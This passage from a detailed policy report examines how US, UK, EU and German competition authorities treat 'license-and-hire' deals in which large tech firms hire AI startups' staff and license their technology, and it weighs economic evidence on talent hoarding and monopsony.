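The timing of the deals fits his explanation less well, since Meta's deal with Scale AI, Google's with Windsurf and Nvidia's with Groq all came after Biden left office. Companies may have doubted that the new administration would be more lenient, or they may have liked the structure's speed and flexibility regardless of who was in charge.

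Mark Meador, another Republican commissioner, spoke at an antitrust conference in Palo Alto the day before Ferguson's interview. In his *Keynote Address* (Meador, 2026), he said that large companies might hire talented people mainly to keep them from competitors. He called this "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor", and said that contracts restricting where employees can work next would make it worse. He also thought companies might be structuring the deals to avoid notification.

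Meador argued that the principles courts had applied for decades to predatory hiring and to purchases of young competitors would also work for talent deals, and he did not ask for new law. He said the FTC could examine such a deal even if nobody had filed notice of it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026).

In March, a senior FTC official went further, saying that the deals clearly amount to acquisitions of assets covered by antitrust law (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*). A week later, the agency's top antitrust official said that the deals appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*).

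These remarks seem to conflict with the position of the FTC's own Premerger Notification Office, which has long held that a non-exclusive license is not an asset for filing purposes. The first official may have meant Section 7, which courts can read more broadly than the filing rules. Either way, a speech does not withdraw the office's advice, and companies can still cite it.

### The ruling against the notification form

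Meanwhile, the FTC was in court over the form companies use to report a merger. It had adopted a much longer version in October 2024, which took effect in February 2025. The agency estimated that the average filing would take 105 hours to prepare, up from 37. Business groups sued, and on 12 February 2026 Jeremy Kernodle, a federal judge in Texas, struck the new form down.

The HSR Act lets the FTC demand information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging a merger. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026), Kernodle read this to mean that a new requirement's benefits must reasonably outweigh its costs. The new form would cost companies about $139 million a year, and the FTC could not name one illegal merger that it would have stopped in the old form's 46-year history. The agency also said the form would save its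 staff time, but 92% of reported deals never prompt an investigation or further questions, so most companies would pay for a benefit that arose only in other companies' deals.

The FTC appealed, but on 19 March the appeals court refused to keep the new form in force during the appeal, so companies went back to the old one.

Kernodle's ruling concerned what companies must put in a filing, not which deals they must file, so it leaves the FTC's power to define terms such as "asset" intact. A rule on license-and-hire deals could also answer some of his objections, because it would put costs on a small number of companies, whereas the form applied to everyone who filed. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260* (Robinson, 2026) gives a preliminary count of 2,555 deals filed in the year to September 2026. The FTC could also argue that even a perfect form gives it no information about deals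 that companies don't file.

But the ruling does make evidence more important. Opponents of a new rule would ask the FTC to name a license-and-hire deal that harmed competition and that a filing would have stopped. The agency has investigated such deals since 2024 without bringing a public case, so it currently has little evidence to offer.

### The request for comment

Six days after the setback in the appeals court, the FTC and the DOJ asked the public how to rewrite the filing requirements. Their *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* said they were seeing more unreported deals with "the practical effect of eliminating a market participant". Some of these combined a license with hiring and left the startup intact but unable to compete. The agencies were concerned that companies had structured some of the unreported deals to avoid filing.

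They said they were considering changes to both the form and the regulations. For license-and-hire deals, the regulations matter far more because they determine who has to file. A new question on the form would apply only to companies already filing for some other reason.

Only question 13 of the request's 24 numbered questions addresses these deals. In it, the agencies ask people to identify strategies that investors use to evade filing and to suggest revisions. They also ask whether the current rules "adequately capture" licensing agreements, acqui-hires and reverse acqui-hires. They do not suggest a definition, a minimum payment or a share of the workforce that would trigger a filing, so they were still deciding whether to act.

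The same passage covers convertible securities, which an investor can later turn into voting shares. Companies may not have to file until the conversion, and the agencies wrote that the deal may already have removed a competitor by then.

More than 50 comments had arrived when the period closed on 26 May, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *HSR Update* (2026). Many were mainly about the form.

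### The case for requiring notice

The basic argument for a filing requirement is that without one, companies can finish a license-and-hire deal while officials are still asking questions, and the deal may then be even harder to undo than an ordinary merger.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, disputed this in *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026). It wrote that the agencies can challenge harmful deals afterwards and that these deals pose no general problem of "unscrambling the eggs". That is plausible for the license, which a court could modify or cancel, but much less so for the team, since no court can send engineers back. Ferguson has said that unwinding completed deals can be difficult.

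The attorneys general of California, Connecticut, Rhode Island, Washington state and the District of Columbia supported more disclosure. In one of their examples, California Cancer Associates for Research and Excellence, an oncology practice with 38 physicians, planned to employ the staff of a urology practice with six. The deal involved no purchase price or sale of assets, so a rule based on payment size would have missed it.

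The practices still had to notify California's Office of Health Care Affordability. State rules require notice when a deal is likely to raise one party's annual California revenue by at least $10 million or 20%, if that party also meets certain size and location tests. The office did a preliminary review and decided that it did not need a full one.

The example shows that a government can require notice of a hiring deal based on its expected effect, then clear a harmless one without a full investigation. The thresholds would not work well for AI, because $10 million is trivial revenue for Nvidia and a startup whose staff are worth billions may have almost no revenue to add.

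The attorneys general also asked that companies filing a merger be required to disclose relevant earlier acqui-hires as well as ordinary acquisitions, so that officials could see patterns across deals. The expanded form had covered acquisitions in the previous five years. Under such a rule, Nvidia might have had to list its deals with Enfabrica and Groq when it next filed for a related purchase. This would be easier to adopt than a new filing requirement, but officials would get the information only after those deals had closed.

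### The case for leaving hiring alone

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center in Portland, Oregon, made the fullest legal argument against a filing requirement. Its comment relies on the view that employment is not an acquisition. Each worker may refuse an employer's offer, and a startup can't transfer an employment contract without the employee's consent. ICLE also quotes Section 6 of the Clayton Act, which states that human labor "is not a commodity or article of commerce".

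Congress wrote that sentence in 1914 chiefly to protect unions from antitrust suits, so it is weak authority on merger filings. The point about consent is stronger, but it doesn't account for the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars that go to the startup rather than to the workers, and a rule could cover that payment without treating anyone as property.

ICLE believes the agencies should show that specific license-and-hire deals have caused harm before they require notice of all such deals. It does not claim that every deal is harmless, and it accepts that the government can use Section 7 against a license that is non-exclusive only on paper.

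That demand follows naturally from the Texas ruling, but it is partly circular. Officials know least about the deals that companies do not report, so they lack evidence in part because of the reporting gap they want to close.

NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, defended the deals. In *Comment of NetChoice*, Hedger (2026) described them as a larger company hiring a small team from a struggling startup, often licensing what the team had built. He argued that this gives investors and employees some return and puts the engineers to work elsewhere. He cited a survey finding that 58% of American startup founders hope to sell their companies, while 17% hope for a stock market listing.

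His description fits the early deals of this type much better than the recent ones, since investors or would-be buyers had valued Windsurf and Groq in the billions. Hedger also wrote that a non-exclusive license by its nature leaves the startup in the market. That may be true of the license alone, but the agencies are concerned about the license combined with the team's departure.

His argument about procedure was stronger. NetChoice argued that the agencies would exceed their authority by expanding the filing requirement through informal "clarifications", and should use formal rulemaking, which would let companies comment.

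In *The FTC and DOJ Want to Rewrite Merger Filing Rules*, the startup advocacy group Engine warned that a broad definition could cover hiring and licensing that startups do every day. It added that companies turn to license-and-hire deals partly because ordinary acquisitions have become costly and uncertain. If so, the better remedy is to make merger review quicker and more predictable, which Ferguson says he is doing.

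These practical objections are much weaker against a rule like the one Fridman proposes, which would cover hiring only when it comes with a large payment to the startup. Few businesses routinely make such payments, and those that do can handle the paperwork.

The agencies could also learn more before deciding. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to provide information for a study without accusing them of anything. It used this power to study unreported acquisitions that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made from 2010 to 2019. WilmerHale and the American Action Forum suggested a similar study of talent deals. Such a study would provide some of the evidence that the Texas court found missing, though probably not quickly.

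### From June to December 2026

In an interview published on 18 June by MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, Ferguson said the FTC had become better at learning of these deals before they closed and at requesting information early, although the companies' view was that "they don't have to file with us at all." He said the agency was "actively studying" whether its existing tools were sufficient. He also said that such deals used to involve a handful of engineers, and that each new billion-dollar deal made him "a little nervous".

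If the FTC learns of a deal early, its staff can decide whether the deal resembles a merger and, if necessary, ask a court to stop it. But the companies do not have to wait for that decision, whereas a merger filing would require them to wait. MLex's account includes no figures or examples, so it is hard to say how much the agency's detection has improved.

Ferguson also told companies that they no longer needed the license-and-hire structure, saying he would block illegal deals but would not hold up legal ones. The DOJ has also tried to speed up reviews by offering a more targeted version of the second request, a change that lawyers at Paul Weiss described as friendly to business in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*. Faster reviews would weaken one motive for license-and-hire deals but not the others.

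Any new rule is still some way off. The FTC told the appeals court in May that it aimed to publish any proposal by the end of 2026, and the court paused the case over the form until then. Even if the FTC meets that target, it must then take comments, answer them and write a final version. The old rules will very likely remain in force into 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Pre-2025 HSR rules to stay in place for now* (2026). The proposal might also cover only the form and leave out license-and-hire deals.

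The government has continued to pursue other filing violations. Robinson reports that a proposed $250 million penalty against the investment firm KKR has a court deadline of 22 December. A single violation would take almost 13 years to reach that sum at the maximum daily rate, so the penalty presumably covers many violations. A company that made one license-and-hire deal without filing would face a far smaller penalty.

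Several states have passed merger notification laws. Engine lists Washington, Colorado and California, where companies that fail to comply can owe $10,000 to $25,000 a day. These laws require companies to send the state a copy of their federal filing, so they don't cover deals that need no federal filing.

### Congress

Congress could settle the matter by amending the HSR Act to cover license-and-hire deals, so that a court could not object that the FTC had stretched the word "asset". No known bill would do this. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service reviewed recent proposals to expand HSR reporting, and those in the current Congress were about housing purchases.

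On 4 February 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal asked the FTC and the DOJ to use their existing powers to investigate the Scale AI, Windsurf and Groq deals, and to block or reverse any that broke the law. Warren and Wyden had made a similar request during the Biden administration, according to *Warren, Wyden, Blumenthal Call on Federal Regulators to Investigate Meta, Google, NVIDIA* (2026), from Warren's office.

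A broader bill, the CLEAN Mergers Act, might affect the largest deals. Senator Cory Booker introduced it on 29 April 2026 with Warren and three other senators. It would require companies to undo mergers worth more than $10 billion completed during Trump's second term, unless there is proof that the merger did not harm competition, according to *Warren, Booker, Senate Democrats Introduce Bill to Undo Trump’s Corrupt Merger Approvals* (2026), also from Warren's office. Meta's deal with Scale and Nvidia's with Groq both meet the size and date criteria, but the companies would argue that neither was a merger. The same dispute arises under existing law.

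The Senate sent the *Correcting Lapsed Enforcement in Antitrust Norms for Mergers Act* to its Judiciary Committee on the day Booker introduced it (U.S. Congress, 2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

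## How have regulators outside the United States responded?

European officials have been more definite than their American counterparts about how to classify license-and-hire deals. In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the European Commission and Germany's Bundeskartellamt each examined Microsoft's deal with Inflection and concluded that it amounted to a merger. Only the CMA went on to assess whether the merger would harm competition, and it cleared the deal.

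The other two stopped earlier because an authority in Europe can review a deal only if the deal is a merger (a "concentration" in EU law) and the companies are large enough, or active enough locally, for that authority to have jurisdiction.

| Authority | Why it saw a merger | Could it review the deal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | A team and its know-how carried on part of Inflection's business at Microsoft | Yes, because of the companies' share of UK chatbot use | Cleared, 4 September 2024 |
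| European Commission | Microsoft got everything needed to take over Inflection's market position | No, after a court ruling on referrals | Ended without a decision, 18 September 2024 |
| Bundeskartellamt | The hiring and the contracts together were a takeover in practice | No, because Inflection had too few German users | Closed, November 2024 |

### How the CMA defined the business Microsoft acquired

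Under UK law, a merger happens when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", regardless of which company carries them out. The HSR Act instead covers acquisitions of assets or voting securities. The CMA therefore did not have to decide whether a non-exclusive license is an asset, or whether a startup owns what its engineers know.

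It did have to distinguish a business from "bare assets". A company that recruits engineers and buys servers is simply growing. The test comes from a 2015 Supreme Court ruling about the cross-Channel ferry operator SeaFrance. An authority asks whether the buyer gained more than it could have by buying the same things separately on the open market, and whether the extra benefit exists because those things had already worked together. It also looks for "economic continuity", meaning the buyer continues at least part of the old business.

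The Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft met this test because it got a team that already shared projects, priorities and ways of working. The team could start on Microsoft's products immediately, and it continued the consumer AI work it had been doing at Inflection.

The CMA considered the team and its know-how enough on their own to bring the deal under UK review. The license reinforced that conclusion, but the CMA needed neither the license nor the computing clusters that Microsoft also took over to reach it. A company therefore could not avoid UK review just by rewriting the license.

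Microsoft objected that its new employees had each resigned and accepted an individual offer, as workers do in any competitive labor market. The CMA replied that the core of the team had moved, whatever form the contracts took. Microsoft also pointed out that Inflection still owned Pi and all its technology and could use them as it liked. But a buyer only has to acquire part of a business for merger control to apply, and the CMA considered the team the core of Inflection's business.

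A third objection was that Inflection's consumer and business products depended on each other, and that Microsoft had not continued the combination. The CMA again thought it enough that the consumer work had continued.

The reasoning is persuasive for Inflection, where nearly everyone left, but it would be harder to apply to a deal like Google's with Character.AI, where most of the staff stayed. UK law sets no minimum size for an enterprise, and the CMA did not specify in its decision how many engineers make a team. Companies had little precedent to guide them because, according to the law firm Weil, the CMA had never considered an acqui-hire of this kind. The published decision also omits most of the internal documents cited as evidence of continuity, so outsiders cannot judge how strong that evidence was.

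Fridman also cites guidance from foreign competition authorities to support her argument that know-how is an asset. The UK decision supports the economic side of that argument, since it treats know-how as the core of what Microsoft got. It gives less support to the legal side, because an American court would be interpreting the word "assets," which the CMA was not doing.

### How the CMA obtained jurisdiction

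Inflection's UK revenue was too low for the CMA's turnover test, so the CMA relied on its "share of supply" test. That test is met when two companies supply the same kind of product, their combined UK share is at least 25%, and the deal increases the buyer's share.

Microsoft and Inflection together had between 60% and 70% of visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Almost all of those visits were to ChatGPT. The CMA counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's because it considered that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI through its 2019 investment. Inflection's Pi and Microsoft's own Copilot each had 5% or less, so without ChatGPT the two companies would have fallen well short of 25%.

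In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not itself qualify for a merger investigation, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). The two decisions are compatible because, if Microsoft had influence from 2019, later changes to the partnership did not necessarily create a new merger.

Microsoft also argued that the people it hired had no share of supply, because they did not own or offer a chatbot. The CMA attributed Pi's share to them anyway, using figures from just before the deal. Without that step, the test would rarely apply to a license-and-hire deal, since the product normally stays with the company the employees left.

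The CMA reviewed the deal after it was completed. Companies do not have to notify the CMA of most mergers, but it can investigate a completed one and generally has four months from when the deal closes or becomes public, whichever is later. In this case it got extra time, partly because the companies had failed to comply with formal demands for information.

### Why the CMA found no likely harm

The CMA considered whether the deal might reduce competition in consumer chatbots or in foundation models, the general-purpose AI models on which chatbots run. It needed to find only a "realistic prospect" of a substantial loss of competition to send the case to a longer investigation, and it did not have to show that Inflection's future products would have succeeded.

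Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots in the data. Its traffic barely grew between January and April 2024, while visits to many competitors rose substantially. Inflection's selling point was emotional intelligence, but competitors did not see this as a serious threat, and the CMA found that they could easily copy the features if users came to value them.

Inflection's plans to sell models to businesses were at an early stage. None of the potential customers who had looked at its models named a feature that made them more attractive than those of established suppliers.

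The CMA had jurisdiction because any increase in share was enough, but it cleared the deal because Pi's share was far too small to suggest harm. The clearance depended on Inflection's weakness, so it would not protect a company that hired the team of a stronger startup.

The Dutch competition authority, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), was more worried. It feared that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative new entrant, and described Pi as a success whose user base had grown substantially in a short time. Both descriptions of Pi may be accurate, since a chatbot can grow quickly after launch and then stall. But the CMA had examined internal documents and questioned competitors, while the ACM was explaining why it had wanted an investigation. In the ACM's *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, its chairman, Martijn Snoep, said it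 remained to be seen whether there would be any negative consequences.

### The European Commission and the Illumina judgment

The Commission reviews mergers that reach turnover thresholds set by the EU Merger Regulation. Microsoft's deal did not reach them, and the companies had not notified it in any member state. The Commission could therefore review the deal only under Article 22, which lets member states ask the Commission to examine a smaller merger if it affects trade between them and threatens to significantly affect competition in their territory.

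The European Commission (2024) had no doubt that the deal was a concentration, because it included all the assets needed to transfer Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots to Microsoft, and Inflection had announced on the same day that it would shift to a different business. Together these made a "structural change in the market". In July 2024 the Commission concluded that the deal also met the conditions for a referral, so it invited member states to send it the case, and seven did.

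The referrals failed because of a court ruling on a deal in another industry. Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, had bought GRAIL, which develops blood tests for cancer. In 2021 the Commission accepted referrals of that deal from countries whose own laws did not allow them to review it. On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that countries could not refer a deal they had no power to review themselves, and it annulled six referral decisions. Three days after the ruling, the European Commission (2024) announced that it had withdrawn several subsequent decisions in the case, including the one to open an in-depth investigation.

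The judges also said that the Commission may not encourage national authorities to send it such cases, according to The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024). The Commission had done so with Inflection. All seven countries withdrew their requests, and the Commission closed the case on 18 September, one day before its deadline.

The Commission never analyzed whether the deal would harm competition, so it did not clear the deal when its case ended. It said the deal was a concentration but made no formal decision on that point.

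### Germany

The Bundeskartellamt took up the question after the Commission dropped it. Germany has a threshold based on a deal's price, which can cover startups with little revenue. Noerr's *Aqui hire the Microsoft Inflection case and its implications* explains that lawmakers introduced it because a digital company's value may lie in its users and network effects rather than its sales.

According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), the hiring, the license and the financing agreements together amounted to a takeover of Inflection in practice. The deal's value exceeded the €400 million threshold. But the startup must also have substantial operations in Germany at the time of the acquisition, and the authority closed the case because Pi had too few German users.

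Until recently, the Bundeskartellamt had not thought that merger law let it deal with the direct hiring of a startup's key employees, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection*. The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, said after the case that the price threshold allows it to review acqui-hires and prohibit them if necessary.

The German finding is narrower than the CMA's because the Bundeskartellamt considered almost the whole workforce together with the contracts, and did not say that a team alone would be enough. But it has more force because companies must notify the Bundeskartellamt of deals that meet its thresholds. A license-and-hire deal that avoids a filing in the United States could therefore need one in Germany.

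No court has reviewed any of the three conclusions. Microsoft had little reason to appeal, since the CMA had cleared the deal and the other two authorities had dropped their cases. A company whose deal was prohibited would have a strong incentive to argue in court that hiring people is not a merger.

### Call-in powers

Under the Illumina judgment, a country can still refer a deal to the Commission if it has the power to review that deal itself, so it can refer more deals by widening that power. Many countries have done so with a "call-in power", which lets an authority review a deal below the normal thresholds if it sees a risk to competition, without requiring companies to notify every small deal in advance. The ACM asked for such a power when it withdrew its request over Inflection, partly so that it could again refer deals with Europe-wide effects to the Commission.

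Nine EU countries had call-in powers and another 12 were due to get them in the coming years, according to a count given at a Brussels conference and reported by MLex. That would bring the total to 21 of the EU's 27 members.

According to EU Reporter, Italy's version covers deals below the national turnover thresholds that may pose "concrete risks for competition" and meet certain other conditions. Italy used it in 2024 on Nvidia's purchase of the startup Run:ai, then referred the purchase to the Commission. The Commission accepted the referral on 31 October, less than two months after the Illumina judgment. Weil's *Catch me if you can* describes this as part of the Commission's quick shift toward referrals based on call-in powers.

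Nvidia has asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's acceptance of the referral, arguing that the Commission misread Article 22 and breached the Illumina judgment, according to the notice of the case on EUR-Lex. The dispute is about what it means for a country to have the power to review a deal. The argument for the Commission is that Italian law gave Italy that power, which is all the judgment requires. But companies cannot tell in advance whether an authority will use a discretionary power, and thresholds exist so that they can know whether a deal is subject to review.

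Boyce (2026) reported in *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in* that judges at a March 2026 hearing asked why Nvidia had not contested the call-in before Italian courts. The question was awkward for Nvidia because if the call-in was valid in Italy, the referral looks much more like the kind the Illumina judgment allows. The hearing is the latest known step in the case. A win for Nvidia could close the main route by which a small startup's deal reaches the Commission.

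Before calling in a license-and-hire deal, an authority would still have to decide that the deal counts as a merger under its national law, as the Bundeskartellamt did in Germany. Italy didn't face this question because the deal it called in was an ordinary purchase.

### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The UK widened the CMA's jurisdiction in January 2025, when the merger provisions of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 took effect. The CMA can now review a deal if one company has at least 33% of the UK supply of some product and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other company has a link to the UK. This test does not require the two companies to sell the same thing, so the CMA would not have to find an overlap like the one between Pi and ChatGPT. The same law raised a separate turnover threshold from £70 million to £100 million, which takes some smaller deals out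 of review but makes little difference to AI startups with almost no revenue.

The European Commission adopted new merger guidelines on 7 December 2026. They apply to deals notified after 1 January 2027, according to Sky TG24's *Ue, adottate le linee guida su fusioni e acquisizioni* (2026). B.T.'s *EU åbner for større virksomhedsfusioner for at konkurrere globalt* (2026) calls them the first major reform in more than 20 years. The guidelines give more weight to long-term gains in innovation, investment, resilience and sustainability, but the Commission can still block harmful mergers. Germany and France had pushed for changes, according to Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026).

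The guidelines cover how the Commission judges a merger already before it but do not change which deals it can review, so they would not have allowed it to continue its Inflection case.

They could still affect a deal referred to the Commission. The final version includes an "innovation shield", which protects certain deals from objections about lost innovation. The Commission's April draft limited this protection. According to Slaughter and May, the companies' combined share of the relevant research could not exceed 25%, and their share of a related market could not exceed 40% if one company's research project overlapped with the other's business there. Some purchases of startups could exceed those limits, but only if the buyer was neither the largest firm in the relevant market nor a "gatekeeper", a large online platform subject to special EU rules.

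If the final guidelines kept those terms, the shield would probably not cover a merger of Nvidia and Reflection, because AI models depend on chips and Nvidia dominates the chip market. Without the shield, the Commission could examine the deal's effect on innovation, but the deal would not automatically be illegal.

Other parts of the draft are also relevant to license-and-hire deals. It treated harm to workers as a possible reason to object to a merger, for instance if the combined company could hold down wages because engineers had fewer employers to choose from. Crowell's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU* calls this a significant first. The Commission would also closely examine a company's past transactions and internal documents, according to Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission publishes draft revised merger guidelines*. For Nvidia, those transactions could include its deals with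 Groq and Enfabrica.

### What the tests would require for Reflection

If Nvidia hired Reflection's staff and licensed its technology, the CMA would first ask whether part of Reflection's business had continued at Nvidia. Its reasoning in the Inflection case would fit closely if the people who trained Beam moved together to work on Nvidia's Nemotron models. It would fit much less well if Nvidia hired a few dozen researchers and spread them across unrelated projects, and Nvidia could then argue that it had acquired only bare assets.

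UK jurisdiction would probably depend on the 2025 test. Reflection's revenue is far below £100 million, and the older share-of-supply test would apply only if the CMA chose a narrow category, such as open-weight models from American developers, in which Nemotron and Beam together had 25%. It could do so, because the category does not have to match an economic market. Nvidia's position in AI chips would very likely satisfy the first half of the new test, and the CMA would then need only a link between Reflection and the UK. British customers or staff would be the clearest evidence. Free downloads of Beam might also count, since the CMA treated Pi as a UK service even though it was free.

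The European Commission would examine whether the deal transferred Reflection's market position and changed what the remaining company did. It could not review the deal on the basis of turnover, because even the lower EU thresholds require at least two of the companies to have EU sales of more than €100 million each. A member state with its own jurisdiction over the deal would have to refer it to the Commission, probably after calling it in for review.

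The deal would meet Germany's price threshold for a review, since repaying Reflection's investors alone would take several billion dollars. It is unclear whether Reflection has substantial operations in Germany. Its best-known partners are in the United States and South Korea, and it published Beam's weights only in October 2026. The Bundeskartellamt could count Pi's users, but a German company that downloads Beam can run it on its own machines without Reflection knowing. If the authority found enough activity, Nvidia would have to notify it of the deal, and Germany could also refer the case to Brussels without using a call-in power.

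## Do license-and-hire deals harm competition?

No competition authority is known to have found that a license-and-hire deal harmed competition. The CMA published the only detailed assessment, in which it cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection because Inflection was a weak competitor. The rest of the evidence is mostly economic theory and studies of ordinary startup acquisitions.

A license-and-hire deal could remove a competitor from a product market, leave scarce researchers with fewer employers bidding for them, or discourage people from joining or funding startups. Each harm needs its own evidence. For instance, hiring the team of a startup with no product takes nothing away from today's customers, but it may affect researchers' pay.

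### Loss of a competing product

In 2021 the economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma described "killer acquisitions" in the drug industry, in which a company buys a smaller one and shuts down a project that might have competed with its own. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the DOJ's Antitrust Division under President Biden, has suggested that license-and-hire deals may be killer acquisitions in disguise. Without its team, the startup might be unable to keep developing its product, so the large company wouldn't have to shut anything down. According to *Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Haekens, 2026), Character.AI stopped building its own models after its deal with Google because it could not afford to train them, so it might have stopped even without the deal.

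To show this harm, a regulator would need evidence that the startup was likely to become a serious competitor and that no similar company would take its place. Relevant evidence would include the startup's user growth, its ability to raise money, and customers who had switched to it from the large company. The large company's internal documents would also be relevant, as would whether it continued the team's project or dropped it.

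Broughman and colleagues contrast the recent deals with the traditional acqui-hire, in which a startup that had failed to raise more money sold itself shortly before it would have shut down. Such a deal could leave everyone better off without harming consumers, since the startup was about to disappear anyway. The startups in the recent deals were not about to shut down, so they call the motive for those deals anticompetitive.

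They infer too readily that a deal harms competition because it avoids review. A company may avoid review to save time on a deal that regulators would have cleared. A startup with plenty of cash can also be a weak competitor, as the CMA found with Inflection.

A large company could also hire people mainly to keep them from its competitors, as FTC commissioner Mark Meador warned. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023), in *Startup Acquisitions*, analyze two competing companies that could each buy a startup from an unrelated market. Either may buy it to stop the other from getting its staff, even if the purchase would otherwise lose money. Consumers can be worse off because the team does less useful work than it did at the startup. The workers' jobs also become less stable. In PYMNTS's *Acquihires* (2025), the same economists wrote that talent deals in AI now deserve closer scrutiny.

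The economist Giacinta Cestone also notes in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power Discussion* that where skilled people are essential to an industry, a company that secures exclusive access to them can keep competitors from entering or growing.

The best evidence of hoarding would be what the team did after the move, together with documents showing that the company paid more than the team's work was worth to it. A canceled project isn't enough to show hoarding. Amazon closed the lab it had built around Adept's staff after about two years, but a company that had hired the team for its work and found that the project failed would have done the same.

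### Fewer employers competing for researchers

It is odd for a large company that wants only a startup's staff to pay the startup's owners instead of offering the staff more money. *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, 2024) explains this as a way to avoid a bidding war for the staff. Monopsony power is an employer's ability to hold pay down because workers have few other places to go.

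The basic model has one worker, one startup and one large company, and only these two firms can make full use of the worker's skills. The large company has no interest in the startup's product or technology. The worker enjoys working at the startup and would give up some pay to stay there, but neither employer can pay less than a minimum wage. The large company can either bid against the startup for the worker or buy the startup and then set the wage itself.

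Suppose the worker would produce $10 million of value at the startup and $11 million at the large company. The minimum wage is $3 million, and working at the startup is worth another $2 million to the worker. These figures are invented, but the results follow from the model.

| Situation | Worker's pay plus enjoyment | Startup's owners | Large company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No large company is interested | $5 million | $7 million | Nothing | $12 million |
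| The two companies bid for the worker | $11 million | $1 million | Nothing | $12 million |
| The large company buys the startup | $3 million | $7 million | $1 million | $11 million |

In a bidding war, the large company would have to offer $12 million to match the $10 million the startup could pay and make up for $2 million of lost enjoyment. That is more than the worker would produce for it, so the worker would stay at the startup, which would have to pay $9 million. Buying the startup instead costs only $10 million, of which $7 million goes to the owners and $3 million to the worker. The worker ends up worse off than if the large company had never appeared. The purchase also destroys $1 million of value, because neither company accounts for the worker's enjoyment.

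The same reasoning explains why a company might pay for workers it does not need. Suppose the startup has ten such workers, each of whom would produce $13 million at the large company, but the large company can use only eight. Hiring eight directly would cost $96 million and leave a profit of $8 million. Buying the startup would cost $94 million, with $70 million going to the owners and $24 million to wages, and leave a profit of $10 million, even though the price covers two people the company will not keep. If the company could use only seven, hiring them directly would be more profitable.

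The threat of poaching can lower the purchase price further. If the startup's owners expect the large company to bid for their staff after they refuse to sell, they will accept less for the startup, because they would have to raise wages to keep it running independently. Bar-Isaac and colleagues show that a purchase can then go ahead even if the worker gets no special enjoyment from working at the startup and would be more productive there than at the large company.

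Owning shares does not necessarily protect workers. In the model, a worker whose shares carry the right to veto the sale can only gain from the possibility of a purchase. A worker whose shares lack that right still does worse than in a bidding war. A founder with a large stake may gain at the other employees' expense.

#### How well the model fits

The model explains one feature of license-and-hire deals well, the payment for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Microsoft paid Inflection for such a promise, which is fairly close to paying a competing employer to step aside.

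Other features fit less well. Microsoft made individual offers that each worker could refuse, and Inflection remained free to hire. Several wealthy companies want the best AI researchers, and the paper acknowledges that competition from other buyers would make this strategy less attractive. The reported pay packages for founders and star engineers are also far above a minimum wage, although they may still be lower than a bidding war would have produced.

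Relevant evidence would include the offers researchers received before and after a deal, compared with those for similar researchers elsewhere, and contract terms such as a promise by the startup not to rehire anyone. Large technology companies have suppressed bidding for staff before. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe agreed not to poach one another's employees and later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit over those agreements.

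Hiring of AI workers became more concentrated before the current wave of deals. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces job moves in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The 10% of companies that hired the most people from AI jobs made 73% of those hires in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010.

But the comparable share for other jobs was about 83%, so AI hiring was still less concentrated. The leading companies in AI hiring also changed more often: in an average year, 72.6% of the most central U.S. companies kept that position, compared with 90.5% in other hiring. The data are a poor guide to the market for elite researchers because the authors identified AI jobs by keywords, and their ten most central U.S. companies include Walmart and General Motors. The data also end before Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

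Economists disagree about how much power employers have over pay. The evidence on the extent and effects of this power is mixed, according to ICLE's *Labor Monopsony and Antitrust Enforcement*.

### Do acquired workers stay?

A company's hold on a team matters less if its members soon leave for competitors or start their own companies. The most detailed evidence comes from *Organizational Mismatch* (2020), in which the management scholar J. Daniel Kim used US Census records to follow workers at high-tech startups that were bought between 1990 and 2011, when the startups were less than ten years old. The final sample covered 3,700 acquisitions, 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million regular hires who joined the same buyers in the same year. Kim matched the two groups by earnings, age and gender.

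In the first year after the acquisition, 34% of acquired workers left, compared with 12% of ordinary hires. The gap narrowed in later years. High earners, whom a buyer would presumably most want to keep, were more likely to leave.

Kim's explanation is that ordinary hires choose their new employer, while most acquired workers have no say in the sale. Acquired workers who moved from an entrepreneurial startup to a more established kind of company were especially likely to leave, but a similar mismatch made no significant difference among ordinary hires. However, the records don't show whether workers quit or the buyer dismissed them. Kim left out anyone who stayed less than two quarters, which removes many immediate layoffs but not later ones.

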